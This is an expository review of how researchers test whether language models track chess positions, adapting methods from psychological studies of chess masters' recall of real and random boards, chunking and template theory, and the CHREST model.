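# Testing whether language models track world state with methods from expert-memory research

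## What it means to track the state of a world

State tracking means working out how things are now from how they were at the start and what has happened since. A chess player does this when she follows a game from a newspaper column without setting up a board. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may do it too, since many of them can continue a game sensibly when shown its first moves. The model may hold an accurate record of where the pieces are, or it may have been trained on so many games that it can supply the usual next move without such a record. As long as the game stays in common positions, the output looks the same either way, so it can't show which explanation is right.

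A program can predict chess moves without keeping any record of the board. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) predicts the moves of human players with n-gram models, which are essentially tables of how often one item follows a short run of others. These tables look back over four items at most and contain no board or rules, so they can return illegal moves. It is still unclear how much a large language model differs from a very big table of this kind. Psychologists faced a similar question about chess masters and found that their memory for positions depended heavily on whether the position came from a real game. Researchers have begun to apply the psychologists' method to language models.

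### States, actions and rules

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, describe a single light switch, which is about the smallest possible world. The light is on or off, and each action either flips the switch or leaves it alone. If the light is off at first, then after a hundred actions it is on if the number of flips was odd and off if it was even. Someone who remembers only that this light is usually off will often be right without tracking its state.

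The same vocabulary covers larger worlds. The *world state* is the set of facts that fix what can happen next. An *action* changes the state, and the *transition rule* determines which new state follows from the old state and the action. A *legal action* is one that the rules permit in the current state. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, put the relation in essentially this form:

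`s_t = δ(s_{t−1}, a_t)`

Here `s_t` is the state after `t` moves, `a_t` is the move just made, and `δ` is the transition rule. Applying the rule once for each move, starting from the initial state `s_0`, gives exactly one current state. State tracking means computing `s_t` from `s_0` and the list of moves.

The equation defines the right answer, but not how a model must reach it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow a set of objects through a series of shuffles, and found no sign that the models computed one state after another. The models combined neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours, until a single combined shuffle led from the start to the end. Some also used the shortcut of checking whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible final orders. So a model that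 doesn't update step by step may still be tracking state, and the same model can use both real tracking and shortcuts.

A photograph of a chessboard leaves out part of the game's state. It does not show whose turn it is or whether a player may still castle (a joint move of king and rook). Under the Laws of Chess of the international chess federation, FIDE (2022), a player permanently loses the right to castle once the king has moved. The photograph also does not show whether a pawn has just advanced two squares, in which case the opponent may be able to capture it *en passant*, as if it had advanced only one, but only on the next move. It also omits the history needed to claim a draw, which a player may do after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, or when the same position appears for the third time.

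Researchers can partly choose how much of this to include. *Chessformer* (2026) counts information about repetitions as part of the full state, since without it the earlier history could still matter. Walker and Lyons (2026) leave repetitions out of *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, a benchmark built from ten million real games. They describe the state with 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for everything else. Exact-state accuracy is the share of predictions that get all 75 labels right. This standard is strict, but a more lenient one can give a useless prediction a high score. Harang and colleagues point out that a predicted board missing only a king still matches the true board on more than 98% of the squares.

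### How chess reaches a language model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or other short strings. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. A program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model many times, each time making the token that actually came next in the training text slightly more probable.

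Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained models on next-token prediction using only chess moves, with one token for each square. In the basic version, the models never received a description of the board. If they formed an internal record of the position, they did so because it helped them predict moves. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, point out that games between good players contain no illegal moves and few terrible ones, so next-token prediction gives a model no way to distinguish moves the rules forbid from moves strong players avoid.

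A language model can be given a chess position as a list of moves or as a description of the board. The example below shows the first three half-moves of a Sicilian Defence in both forms, with the list of moves in two common notations.

| Form | The game |
| --- | --- |
| Moves, standard notation | `1. e4 c5 2. Nf3` |
| Moves, UCI notation | `e2e4 c7c5 g1f3` |
| Stated board, FEN | `rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2` |

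Chess notation labels the columns of the board a to h and the rows 1 to 8, counting from White's side. Standard notation gives the piece (N for a knight, no letter for a pawn) and the square it moves to. The Universal Chess Interface (UCI) format gives the square the piece leaves and the square it moves to, and adds a letter only when a pawn promotes.

FEN, or Forsyth–Edwards Notation, records the position itself. David Forsyth, a Scottish journalist, devised the notation in the nineteenth century, and Steven Edwards extended it for chess software. The *PGN Reference* specifies six fields. The first lists the rows from the eighth to the first, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares, so `5N2` means five empty squares, a white knight and two more empty squares. Next, `b` means that Black is to move, `KQkq` means that both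 sides keep all their castling rights, and the hyphen means that there is no en passant square. The `1` is the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the `2` is the number of the current move.

A model can read the state directly from the FEN line, but it has to work the state out from a list of moves. How much work this takes depends on the notation. `Nf3` shows that a knight now stands on f3, while `g1f3` shows only that some piece moved there from g1. Merrill and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no transformer (the usual design of language models) with a fixed number of layers can follow every possible chess move sequence, however long. Their proof is for the departure-and-arrival notation, and they remark that standard notation may make the task easier.

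### Histories that end in the same state

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the piece on a square, from a model's internal activations. Li and colleagues caution that a probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. A behavioural test uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

The best behavioural criterion starts from something chess players call transposition. Take the openings 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Nc3 and 1.Nc3 Nf6 2.Nf3. White brings out both knights in each and Black brings out one, and only the order of White's moves differs. Both lead to this position, down to the last counter:

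`rnbqkb1r/pppppppp/5n2/8/8/2N2N2/PPPPPPPP/R1BQKB1R b KQkq - 3 2`

FIDE counts two positions as the same when the same player has the move, the same pieces stand on the same squares and the possible moves are the same. The two openings here lead to the same position by this rule. Black has 22 legal moves after either one: fourteen with pawns, seven with knights and one with a rook. If a tester adds `f6`, the square of Black's developed knight, to either list of moves in UCI notation, the only legal completions are d5, e4, g4, g8 and h5, whichever knight White moved first. But 1.Nc3 is a rare way to begin a game, so a model that relies on familiar sequences has far fewer of them to use after the second opening and may give different answers for the two.

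A model that tracks state must treat any two histories the same way if they end in the same state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this into a measurement called sequence compression. They sample two histories that lead to the same state, collect the continuations the model accepts after each, and check whether it accepts any of them after only one of the histories.

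"Alike" has to mean that the model accepts the same moves as legal, even if it gives them different probabilities. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports that chess language models adapt to the quality of the moves they have seen, so weak moves earlier in a game shift later predictions towards weak moves. This is reasonable for a program that predicts human play, because a person who has played badly so far will probably continue to do so. Such a model could track the position perfectly and still assign different probabilities to Black's replies after the two knight openings. Comparing sets of accepted moves avoids penalizing the model for this, but someone must choose the probability below which a move counts as rejected.

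A model that tracks state must treat equal states alike and also tell different states apart. Vafa and colleagues call the second requirement sequence distinction: when two histories end in different states, the model must accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. They show why this is needed with a simplified Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the board. It still passes the compression test, because it treats all histories alike, and with 1,000 rows its next move is valid in more than 99% of states. It fails only on sequence distinction.

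That continuation can be several moves long. Suppose one game begins 1.e4 e5, and a second begins the same way but continues 2.Ke2 Ke7 3.Ke1 Ke8. The pieces in the second game now stand as they did after the first move, it is White's turn again, and White has the same legal moves in both games. But in the second game both kings have moved, so neither player can castle. This difference can first show up five half-moves later, when White has brought out the king's knight and bishop and tries to castle. A test that checked only the next move would miss it. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that accepted exactly the legal moves after every possible history would have recovered the whole world, but a model that is merely legal almost all the time may be far from recovering it.

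Other researchers have tried to avoid the threshold. Balogh and Jelasity call a model *sound* if the move it chooses is legal after every legal history that has a legal continuation. A single counterexample refutes soundness, and the test doesn't require deciding what counts as a small probability. Soundness is a weaker requirement in one respect, because a sound model might give negligible probability to most of the legal moves. Harang and colleagues instead have the model write out the position, then measure how many legal continuations from the written position are also legal from the true one, and vice versa. They caution that a wrong position may only reflect trouble with the format, though a correct one is strong evidence of tracking.

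### Rules, skill and copying

A model can correctly describe how bishops move and still lose track of a bishop during a game. The rules consist of the function `δ` and the conditions for a legal move, and both take the state as input. An illegal move can therefore come from an error in either the rules or the state. Toshniwal and colleagues show how a prompt can help to tell these errors apart. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6, they add `f1`, the square of a white bishop, and check which square the model predicts as the bishop's destination. Predicting g1 suggests that the model has lost track of which piece is on f1, since bishops can't move sideways, while predicting g2 suggests that it has missed the white pawn on that square.

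Legal play is not even evidence that a model knows the rules if something outside the model enforces them. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model whose surrounding software scores only the moves that a chess library lists as legal, so the model cannot play an illegal move.

Playing skill is also a poor guide to whether a model tracks the board. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses, as its lower baseline, a player that chooses at random among the legal moves. That player always has the correct position and rules, but it plays very badly. Conversely, a model can play excellent opening moves from memory without tracking the board. Toshniwal and colleagues recognised that asking for a move tests knowledge of both the board and strategy, so they trained some of their models to answer a simpler question as well. The tester adds `N` to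 the list of moves, and the model must give the square of a knight that can legally move. Walker and Lyons ask only for the state, not for moves.

A model has nothing to track when the prompt already contains the current board. *ChessArena* (2025), a testbed in which models play chess, found that supplying or withholding the move history changed performance by only 1 to 5 percent in its Blitz mode, where the history mainly helps a model avoid repetitions. Good play under these conditions may show that a model can read a position and apply the rules to it, but not that it can track state. *ChessQA* (2025) tests these three abilities separately in its basic tasks. Some tasks require the model to identify the pieces on a given board, and others require it to list the legal moves. Another set provides a board and one to fifteen moves, and requires the FEN of the resulting position. Copying the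 board from the prompt gives the wrong answer in this set because the moves change the position.

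## The recall experiments with real and random chess positions

The psychologists' method came from an older study of how chess players choose moves, which Adriaan de Groot (1978) describes in *Thought and choice in chess*. He ran the study between 1938 and 1943, when he was a psychology student in Amsterdam and an international chess player. He gave players an unfamiliar position and had them think aloud until they decided on a move. The players ranged up to grandmasters and two world champions. The masters chose better moves but did not calculate deeper, though he had expected both.

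De Groot found a much clearer difference when he tested the players' memory. He showed each player a position from an unfamiliar master game for 2 to 15 seconds, then removed it. The player rebuilt the position on another board, and de Groot counted the pieces on the right squares. Gobet (1998) reports in *Expert Memory* that the grandmaster, who saw the positions for 2 to 5 seconds, placed 93% of the pieces correctly on average, while the weakest subject, about the level of a good club player, barely reached 50%.

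A grandmaster might manage this because he has an exceptional memory for anything he sees, or because he knows a lot about chess positions. To separate the two explanations, researchers had to show the same players a board with the pieces in an unfamiliar position.

### Three players and five seconds

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested recall of real and random positions with a master, a Class A player (two grades below master) and a beginner. The master was probably Hans Berliner, whom they thank for his "masterful performance as a subject". Others had tried random boards earlier but had not published detailed results.

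They took their game positions from real games between people, published in chess books and magazines. Ten came from the middle game, at about White's 21st move, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. Ten were endgames from about the 41st move, with 12 to 15 pieces. They also made eight random placements by moving the pieces of an actual position to random squares.

A partition hid the position from the player. The experimenter took it away for five seconds and put it back, and the player set up whatever he remembered, taking as long as he liked. If he had made any mistake, the experimenter cleared his board and gave him another five-second look, and so on until he got everything right. The random boards were too hard for this, so there the experimenters gave up earlier. Each player worked through five middle-game positions, five endgames and two random boards of each kind. (In the other half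 of the study the players copied positions that stayed in plain view, which helped Chase and Simon work out which pieces they grouped together.)

The table gives the average number of pieces each player placed correctly after the first look. Chase and Simon published the random results as a graph, so those values come from *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996), in which Gobet and Simon read them from the graph.

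| Player | Middle game, real | Endgame, real | Middle game, random placement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Master | about 16 | about 8 | 2.0 |
| Class A | about 8 | about 7 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | about 4 | about 4 | 3.0 |

The difference in recall between stronger and weaker players on the same material is the *skill effect*. Between the master and the beginner it was twelve pieces on real middle-game positions and minus one on random placements. When the size of one effect depends on some other condition, psychologists speak of an interaction, and here it comes to

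`(16 − 4) − (2 − 3) = 13 pieces`

A better general memory, sharper eyesight or greater effort can't explain this, because each would have helped the master on both kinds of board. This is true even if a good memory multiplies what a person recalls instead of adding a fixed amount. The master placed four times as many pieces as the beginner on the real boards, so the same multiple would have given him about twelve on the random ones, but he placed two.

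The endgame results fit the same interpretation. After one look, the master placed only about eight of the 12 to 15 pieces. If he could hold sixteen pieces in mind, he would have rebuilt every endgame perfectly. His advantage also came entirely from the first look. On the looks just after it, he typically added about four pieces, while the other two players added five or six, though they had more left to add.

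Sixteen pieces is well short of the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's best players had managed. Chase and Simon suspected that their choice of positions explained the gap. Several came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, some came from games between players below master strength, and the master complained that certain positions looked "unreasonable". So they tried nine more from a book of puzzles based on master games, none of them in mid-exchange. The master's score rose from 62% to 81%, the Class A player's from 34% to 49% and the beginner's from 18% to 33%. Recall seems to depend on how typical a position is, even among real ones. The master recognised four of the nine games but did only slightly better on them, placing 83% of the pieces compared with 79% in the rest.

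The most famous part of the result, the recall of random positions, is based on only six reconstructions. The experiment tested one person at each of three skill levels, and each person saw two random middle-game boards in the memory test.

### A small advantage on random boards

Textbooks overstated the finding by claiming that experts lose their whole advantage when the material is random, and Simon himself helped to correct this. He and Gobet collected every experiment they could find in which chess players saw randomly placed pieces, at least 20 to a board on average, for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in twelve of the thirteen experiments, and the exception was the one from 1973. If skill made no difference, the strongest group would do better in at least twelve of thirteen experiments only about 17 times in 10,000.

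Stronger players have only a small advantage on random boards, though. On the Elo scale of chess strength, Class A runs from 1,800 to 2,000 points and masters start at 2,200. An extra 400 points was associated with about one more piece on random boards and about five more on game positions. According to Gobet, after a five-second look at a random board, masters place 5.5 pieces on average and the weakest players 2.6. So even after the correction, skill makes a larger difference on game positions than on random boards, though it makes some difference on both.

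Researchers took more than twenty years to notice this because their experiments were too small. The *power* of an experiment is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and it falls as the effect or the number of participants gets smaller. Seven of the thirteen experiments had ten participants or fewer, and the largest had 40. Gobet and Simon mark only two as having found a statistically significant difference between skill levels. The estimates also varied widely. In one experiment with 13 players the strongest group was ahead by half a piece, and in another with 21 players it was ahead by five. Most of the researchers had included random boards only as a control, and a researcher who found no significant difference among nine participants had little reason to look further.

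The psychologist Neil Charness suggested to Gobet and Simon that masters might score higher because they guess more often or guess better. Gobet and Simon checked this by counting wrongly placed pieces in two of their experiments. Masters misplaced an average of 2.4 pieces in one experiment and 1.0 in the other, while Class A players misplaced 3.9 and 3.4. These differences were not significant, but they do not support the idea that the masters scored higher by guessing more.

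The masters' remaining advantage on random boards could come from better general memory, which the random boards were meant to exclude. Gobet and Simon argue against this by citing psychological tests that Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik gave leading masters in 1927, including one of visual memory on eight-by-eight grids. The masters beat non-players only where the material was related to chess. Gobet and Simon think the advantage arises because someone who has stored a great many patterns will occasionally find one on a random board by chance. They also cite evidence that masters know the empty board better, since they are better than novices at deciding whether a named square, such as e4, is white or black.

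Gobet and Simon varied the viewing time from 1 to 60 seconds. Stronger players recalled positions better at every duration, and their advantage grew with viewing time.

Experts in other fields also keep some advantage on random material. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, gathered 55 experiments in which, for example, programmers tried to recall shuffled lines of code or bridge players tried to recall unordered hands. Experts did better than novices in 49 of them. Sala and Gobet had enough data on 28 groups, with 903 people in total, to calculate the correlation between expertise and recall of random material, which was .41 (95% confidence interval .29 to .51). Small studies with weak results often go unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to .29. By the usual reading of a correlation,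 expertise would then account for about 8% of the variation in recall, or 17% without the correction.

The figure was .42 for games, .36 for programming and .69 for music. For sports it was .30, which came from only three groups and was not statistically significant. Sala and Gobet suspect that the musical material was less random than the rest. In one set of experiments the musicians had to recall five notes, each in one of nine places on the stave, which allows far fewer arrangements than 25 pieces on 64 squares. "Random" evidently means different things in different studies, so a skill effect on random material is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers made the material.

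Sala and Gobet calculated these correlations only for random material, so their analysis confirms that experts keep some advantage but does not show how much of it they lose. The best estimate of that loss still comes from chess, where players recall one more piece from random positions, and five more from real ones, for every 400 Elo points.

### Following a game without a board

Randomly placed pieces usually form a position that is impossible as well as unfamiliar. In a recent study that PsyPost describes, players had five seconds to look at each of 40 boards, half from real matches and half from a Python script that scattered the pieces. Eleven chess coaches confirmed that the scattered positions would never come up in a legitimate game. A player may do badly on such boards because the boards lack familiar patterns, or because they lack regularities that the rules create. Random legal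 play, in which each move is chosen at random from the legal ones, avoids this problem. The game soon looks odd, but every position can be reached from the starting position under the ordinary rules.

Psychologists have used random legal play in experiments on blindfold chess, in which a player hears the moves and never sees the board. Blindfold chess is the closest human counterpart to a language model that receives only a list of moves. Strong players can play several blindfold games at once, and George Koltanowski played 50. The French psychologist Alfred Binet studied such players in the 1890s and at first assumed that they kept a kind of photograph of the board in mind. In their answers to his questionnaire, they described something much more abstract. One replied, in a passage de Groot quotes, "We know only that it is a Knight or a Pawn".

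Pertti Saariluoma began testing this systematically about a century later. In a 1991 experiment, he dictated games at one move every two seconds and asked players where all the pieces stood after 15 moves and again after 25. One was an actual game, one consisted of random legal moves, and one consisted of random moves that could break the rules. Gobet reports that after 15 moves, masters could locate the pieces almost perfectly in both the actual game and the random legal one. In the game with illegal moves they got less than 20% right, only slightly better than novices. After 25 moves, their recall was still close to 90% for the actual game but had dropped to 60% for the random legal one.

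The dictation gave the starting and ending squares of every move. *The mind's eye in blindfold chess*, by Campitelli and Gobet, gives `2. Ng1-f3 d7-d6` as a sample of the notation. Someone with a board and pieces could carry out illegal moves from such a list as easily as legal ones, without knowing any chess. Missing information therefore can't explain why the masters' performance collapsed with illegal moves. At two seconds a move, they evidently weren't just keeping a list of which piece stood where.

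The comparison after 25 moves is the more useful one for testing language models. Illegal moves both break the rules and scramble the position faster, so their two effects are mixed together. The actual game and the random legal game were equally long and followed the same rules, yet masters' recall was about 30 percentage points lower for the random one. Masters still did far better than novices on random legal games, and after 15 moves their recall was nearly perfect. Saariluoma's explanation is that random legal games move only slowly away from positions in which a master can find something familiar. If so, a test that stops after a few random moves will mostly miss the drop in recall.

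In a second paper from 1973, Chase and Simon also asked players to recall sequences of moves. Stronger players remembered more, even when the moves were random, and everyone was slower to reproduce the random ones. The players had about two minutes with each sequence, compared with five seconds in the board test, so they had time to commit much of it to long-term memory.

Other experiments give some idea of what the players keep in mind. Saariluoma had people do a second task while he dictated the moves. They became worse at locating the pieces when the task was visual or demanded general attention, but not when it only occupied their speech. This suggests that they were keeping something spatial in mind and not repeating the moves to themselves. None of the three tasks made them worse if it came after the dictation. Saariluoma and Virpi Kalakoski later showed the moves on a screen instead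 of reading them out, which made no difference. Replacing the moving piece with a dot made little difference either, presumably because players who know where everything stands already know which piece is on the square. Given more time, weaker players improved but did not catch up with stronger ones.

Campitelli and Gobet examined tracking errors more closely. They showed eight masters and eight Class A players grandmaster games on a screen that displayed only the current move. The piece appeared for one second on its starting square and two seconds on its destination. The players had to follow two games together, switching every ten half-moves, and reconstruct both positions after 10, 30 and 50 half-moves. Across all players, wrongly placed pieces averaged 1.7% after 10 half-moves, 15.5% after 30 and 30.0% after 50. The overall figure was 6.0% for masters and 25.5% for Class A players. When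 asked at the end to replay the games from the beginning, masters got 86.4% of the moves right and Class A players 41.1%.

In some rounds the screen also showed irrelevant pieces, which the players had no trouble ignoring if the pieces didn't move. In a second experiment, with stronger players, the irrelevant pieces came from another game and changed as it went on. Recall dropped by 14.5 percentage points when they changed every half-move and by 17.3 when they changed every ten. When players put a piece on the wrong square, they most often chose a square it had occupied earlier in the same game. They had recorded the position correctly and then failed to update it. They mixed up the two games less often. All the games were real ones, so the error pattern for random legal play may differ.

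The score in these tests is the number of pieces placed on the right squares, which covers only part of the world state. Chase and Simon did not tell their players whose turn it was. De Groot told his players, but the reconstruction did not test whether they remembered. The tests also don't measure whether someone can apply the rules. A beginner who remembers four pieces out of 25 may still play legal chess when he can see the board. In the blindfold experiments, the player carries out each move mentally, but the experimenter supplies the moves, so the player never has to judge whether a move is legal.

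Saariluoma and Kalakoski went beyond recall in their later work. *Apperception and imagery in blindfold chess* (1998) reports that players remember the parts of a position that matter to the play much better than the parts that don't. Campitelli and Gobet note that this difference disappeared when the players had to count the white and black pieces instead of looking for White's best move. Another task tested playing skill rather than knowledge of the rules. Players had to solve a tactical problem in a position they had only heard, and they did better when the surrounding pieces came from a real game than when they were random.

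## Chunks, templates and constraints as explanations of expert recall

A strong chess master can reproduce 20 or more pieces after a five-second look, yet short-term memory seems to hold only about five items. Chase and Simon concluded that each item must stand for four or five pieces, and they called such an item a *chunk*. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, define a chunk as a symbol in long-term memory that can have any number of parts and that a person retrieves by a single act of recognition. On this view, short-term memory holds only a label that leads to the stored group of pieces, so a group the player has never stored isn't a chunk, even if it forms a neat pattern on the board.

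### How to find a chunk

Nobody can observe a label in memory, so Chase and Simon looked for signs of one in players' behavior. In their copying task, where the position stayed in view, they assumed that a player took in one chunk with each glance at it. Players in this task seldom took more than two seconds between pieces unless they looked at the original again, so Chase and Simon treated a gap of more than two seconds in the recall task as the boundary between two chunks.

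If this is right, two pieces from the same chunk should share more relations than two pieces from different chunks. Chase and Simon checked each pair of successive pieces for five relations: one attacks the other, one defends the other, they stand on adjacent squares, they have the same colour, or they are the same kind of piece. The table shows how often pairs from real positions had none of these relations and how often they had all of them except attack. Pairs with all but attack were nearly always two pawns in a chain.

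| Two pieces placed in succession | No relation | All relations except attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying, within one glance | 2.8% | 23.0% |
| Copying, after a new glance | 20.3% | 0.9% |
| Recall, gap of up to 2 seconds | 3.1% | 17.9% |
| Recall, longer gap | 25.8% | 2.6% |
| Any two pieces on the board | 32.0% | 1.6% |

Grouping by glances and grouping by gaps give much the same results. Across all combinations of relations, the figures for a single glance correlate at .89 with those for short gaps and only .18 with those for long ones.

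These figures come from three players, who handled real pieces and could pick up several at once, so hand size may have limited chunk size. Gobet and Simon repeated the tasks with 26 players on a computer, where each piece needed its own mouse clicks. After they subtracted mouse-movement time, 79.5% of gaps within a glance were shorter than two seconds, compared with 1.1% of gaps that included a new glance. The chunks were also much larger than before. In recall, the largest chunk on a board averaged 16.8 pieces for masters, while the 1973 master had never exceeded seven.

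The new experiment also showed a weakness in the copying measure. Masters studied the position for dozens of seconds before placing any pieces and looked back only 2.5 times on average. One master copied whole positions after a single look. Masters can't have been taking in only four or five pieces per glance, so the pauses between placements during recall are better evidence of chunks.

Using time gaps to separate chunks could split later chunks artificially, because people generally slow down as they recall more items. Gobet and Simon checked this by defining chunks through relations between pieces instead, putting two successive pieces in the same chunk if they shared at least two relations. Gaps within these chunks grew by about half over the course of 30 pieces, while gaps between them doubled, so slowing down explains only part of the pattern. But the two definitions disagreed on about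 a quarter of the placements in recalled game positions. Timing also puts each piece in only one chunk, although players sometimes draw overlapping groups when asked to mark the groups they see.

A more serious objection is that a short gap may reflect a group that the player noticed on the spot. Gobet and Simon could predict the average gap within a chunk, in seconds, from three of the five relations:

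`gap = 1.754 − 0.266 × same kind − 0.287 × same colour − 0.180 × adjacent`

Each relation counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The predicted time is about 1.0 second for two adjacent white pawns and about 1.8 seconds for two unrelated pieces. Attack and defence, the relations that require knowledge of chess, did not improve the prediction. Gobet and Simon reply that colour, kind and proximity matter in chess as well. This is true, but someone who had never played could also group pieces by these features.

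Evidence from random boards strengthens the objection. In *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) found that players recalling these boards placed as many as six or seven pieces in quick succession, and not all of these groups resembled patterns from real games. Gobet and Simon suggest that players sometimes remember a description, such as three white pawns on a diagonal starting from a1. A short gap between placements therefore shows that a player grouped the pieces, but not that the group was already in memory.

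Other experiments make it unlikely that chunks are only a product of the timing method. Charness read out positions piece by piece and varied the order. People remembered most when he grouped the pieces by their chess relations, less when he went column by column, and least when the order was random.

### Twenty-four pieces in a few chunks

One of Gobet and Simon's practice positions has exactly 24 pieces:

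`2kr3r/pp3ppp/2p1p3/q4n2/3P4/3BQ2P/PPP2PP1/1K1R3R`

Someone who knows no patterns must remember 24 separate facts, each a piece and its square. An experienced player might divide the board as follows, though the exact groups would differ between players.

| Group | Pieces | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White's castled king | king b1, rook d1, pawns a2, b2, c2 | 5 |
| Black's castled king | king c8, rook d8, pawns a7, b7, c6 | 5 |
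| Black's other wing | rook h8, pawns e6, f7, g7, h7 | 5 |
| White's other wing | rook h1, pawns f2, g2, h3 | 4 |
| White's centre | queen e3, bishop d3, pawn d4 | 3 |
| Left over | Black's queen a5 and knight f5 | 2 |

A player with room for five items in memory could hold five separate pieces, or the first five groups, which contain 22 pieces. Later work suggests that the limit is lower. *Chunks in expert memory*, which compared a physical board with a computer display, reports that players usually replaced no more than three chunks from memory. Three separate pieces are 12.5% of this board, close to the 12.4% that Class A players recalled from random boards in the 1998 experiment. The three largest groups contain 15 pieces, or 62.5%. But the masters in that experiment recalled 92% of game positions, so three chunks of this size aren't enough to explain their recall.

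Chunking theory also had difficulty explaining why a distracting task between seeing the board and rebuilding it does little harm to chess players' recall. If the labels sit only in short-term memory, the task should push them out, so some of the information must reach long-term memory within seconds.

Gobet and Simon proposed *templates* to solve both problems. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core, typically about a dozen pieces, and open slots that a player can fill quickly. In the position above, the core might contain both castled kings and most of the pawns, and the slots might record where the queens, the bishop and the knight stand, so that one label covers nearly the whole board. Templates often correspond to familiar openings, such as the Panov–Botvinnik Attack in the Caro-Kann Defence. Gobet and Simon think each may take hours to learn, so masters would have several thousand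 and Class A players only a few.

### How CHREST learns and recalls positions

Template theory is also implemented as a computer program, CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and Retrieval Structures), so researchers can test it on the same boards as people. *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory* (Gobet and Waters, 2003) trained the program on about 50,000 positions from master games.

During training, a simulated eye moves around each board and takes in the pieces within two squares of its focus. The program sorts these pieces through a *discrimination network*, which works like the keys botanists use to identify plants. At each branch, the next piece and its square determine which link to follow. The search ends at a node containing a stored pattern, which the program compares with the board.

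Suppose the stored pattern consists of white pawns on f2, g2 and h2. If the board also has a white king on g1, the program can add the king to the pattern, a process called familiarisation. If the h-pawn is on h3 instead of h2, the pattern and the board conflict, so the program creates a new branch with a new node, a process called discrimination. Templates develop from nodes with at least five elements. When more than three of the nodes below such a node share a square, a kind of piece or a smaller chunk, the program creates a slot for that type of information.

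In the recall test, the program's eye moves around an unfamiliar board for five simulated seconds. Whenever the program recognises a pattern, it places a pointer to that pattern in short-term memory, which holds up to three pointers. Creating a new node takes about eight seconds, which is too long for the test, but adding to an existing pattern takes two seconds and filling a template slot takes a quarter of a second. A program that has found a template can therefore store many more details than one that has found only ordinary chunks. When the time is up, the program rebuilds the board from the information its pointers lead to.

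The same process gives larger networks a small advantage on random boards. Take the three pawns on f2, g2 and h2 again, and scatter the pieces of a position that has six white pawns. The chance that white pawns land on all three squares is

`(6/64) × (5/63) × (4/62) ≈ 1 in 2,083`

Any one pattern rarely appears by chance, but a program that stores many thousands of patterns is more likely to find one than a program that stores only a few. Templates contribute almost nothing here because their cores are too large to appear by chance.

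In *Memory for the Meaningless*, Gobet (1998) measured the effect with CHREST networks of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 nodes. With room for four chunks in short-term memory, the networks recalled 10.5%, 15.6% and 20.3% of the pieces on random boards. Class A players, experts and masters recalled 11.7%, 17.0% and 23.7% when they had ten seconds or less to study the board. Gobet matched network sizes to playing strength only loosely, so the close agreement between the figures is weak evidence. The direction of the effect is better evidence, because CHREST produced it when textbooks still maintained that masters had no advantage on random boards. This conflict led Gobet and Simon to review the thirteen earlier experiments.

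### How many chunks, and whether they include the squares

Psychologists often say that a chess master knows 50,000 chunks. The figure goes back to Simon and Gilmartin, who in 1973 wrote a program that recalled positions about as well as a Class A player. They extrapolated from its performance to that of masters and estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Fifty thousand is a convenient number within that range and roughly the size of an educated person's vocabulary.

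The estimate depends heavily on the program. Gobet and Waters needed a CHREST network of 300,009 chunks to match the recall of their grandmasters, and one of 1,010 to match weak club players. At eight seconds per chunk, the larger network would take about 670 hours to build if nothing were forgotten. A grandmaster could feasibly study for that long, but this doesn't show that grandmasters have that many chunks.

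The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that 2,500 chunks might be enough, because a chunk could record how pieces relate to each other without recording their squares. A white king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2 would then be the same chunk as a king on b1 behind pawns on a2, b2 and c2, so one stored chunk could cover the same arrangement in many places on the board.

Gobet and Simon tested this with mirror images. They showed 25 players game positions in their original form, reflected top to bottom with the colours exchanged, reflected left to right, or reflected both ways. All of these changes preserve attacks and defences. They also preserve the value of the position, except in the rare cases where a player can still castle. If chunks contained only relations, recall should have stayed the same.

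Reflecting the board left to right reliably lowered recall, while reflecting it top to bottom made no reliable difference. Masters recalled 77.3% of the pieces on boards without a left-to-right reflection and 62.9% on boards with one. Experts dropped from 49.7% to 38.6% and Class A players from 34.5% to 27.5%. The position of the kings probably explains much of this drop. After 20 moves, more than 80% of kings stand on the right-hand side of the board as White sees it, and the reflection moves them to the left, where familiar patterns for them are much rarer.

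The average loss was 10.3 percentage points, compared with 11.4 in a simplified version of CHREST that always stored the squares. This is good evidence against the extreme form of Holding's view, but it does not establish the figure of 50,000. Players may also have some general chunks. Gobet and Simon accept that masters know concepts such as the fork, in which one piece attacks two others, regardless of where it occurs on the board.

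Saariluoma reached a similar conclusion by dividing boards into quarters. When he swapped two quarters of a position, players remembered the displaced pieces even less well than pieces on random boards. They might have ignored the parts that looked wrong, so he then built boards from quarters of four different games, leaving each quarter in its usual place. Players recalled these about as well as real positions, so local patterns on their usual squares were evidently enough for good recall.

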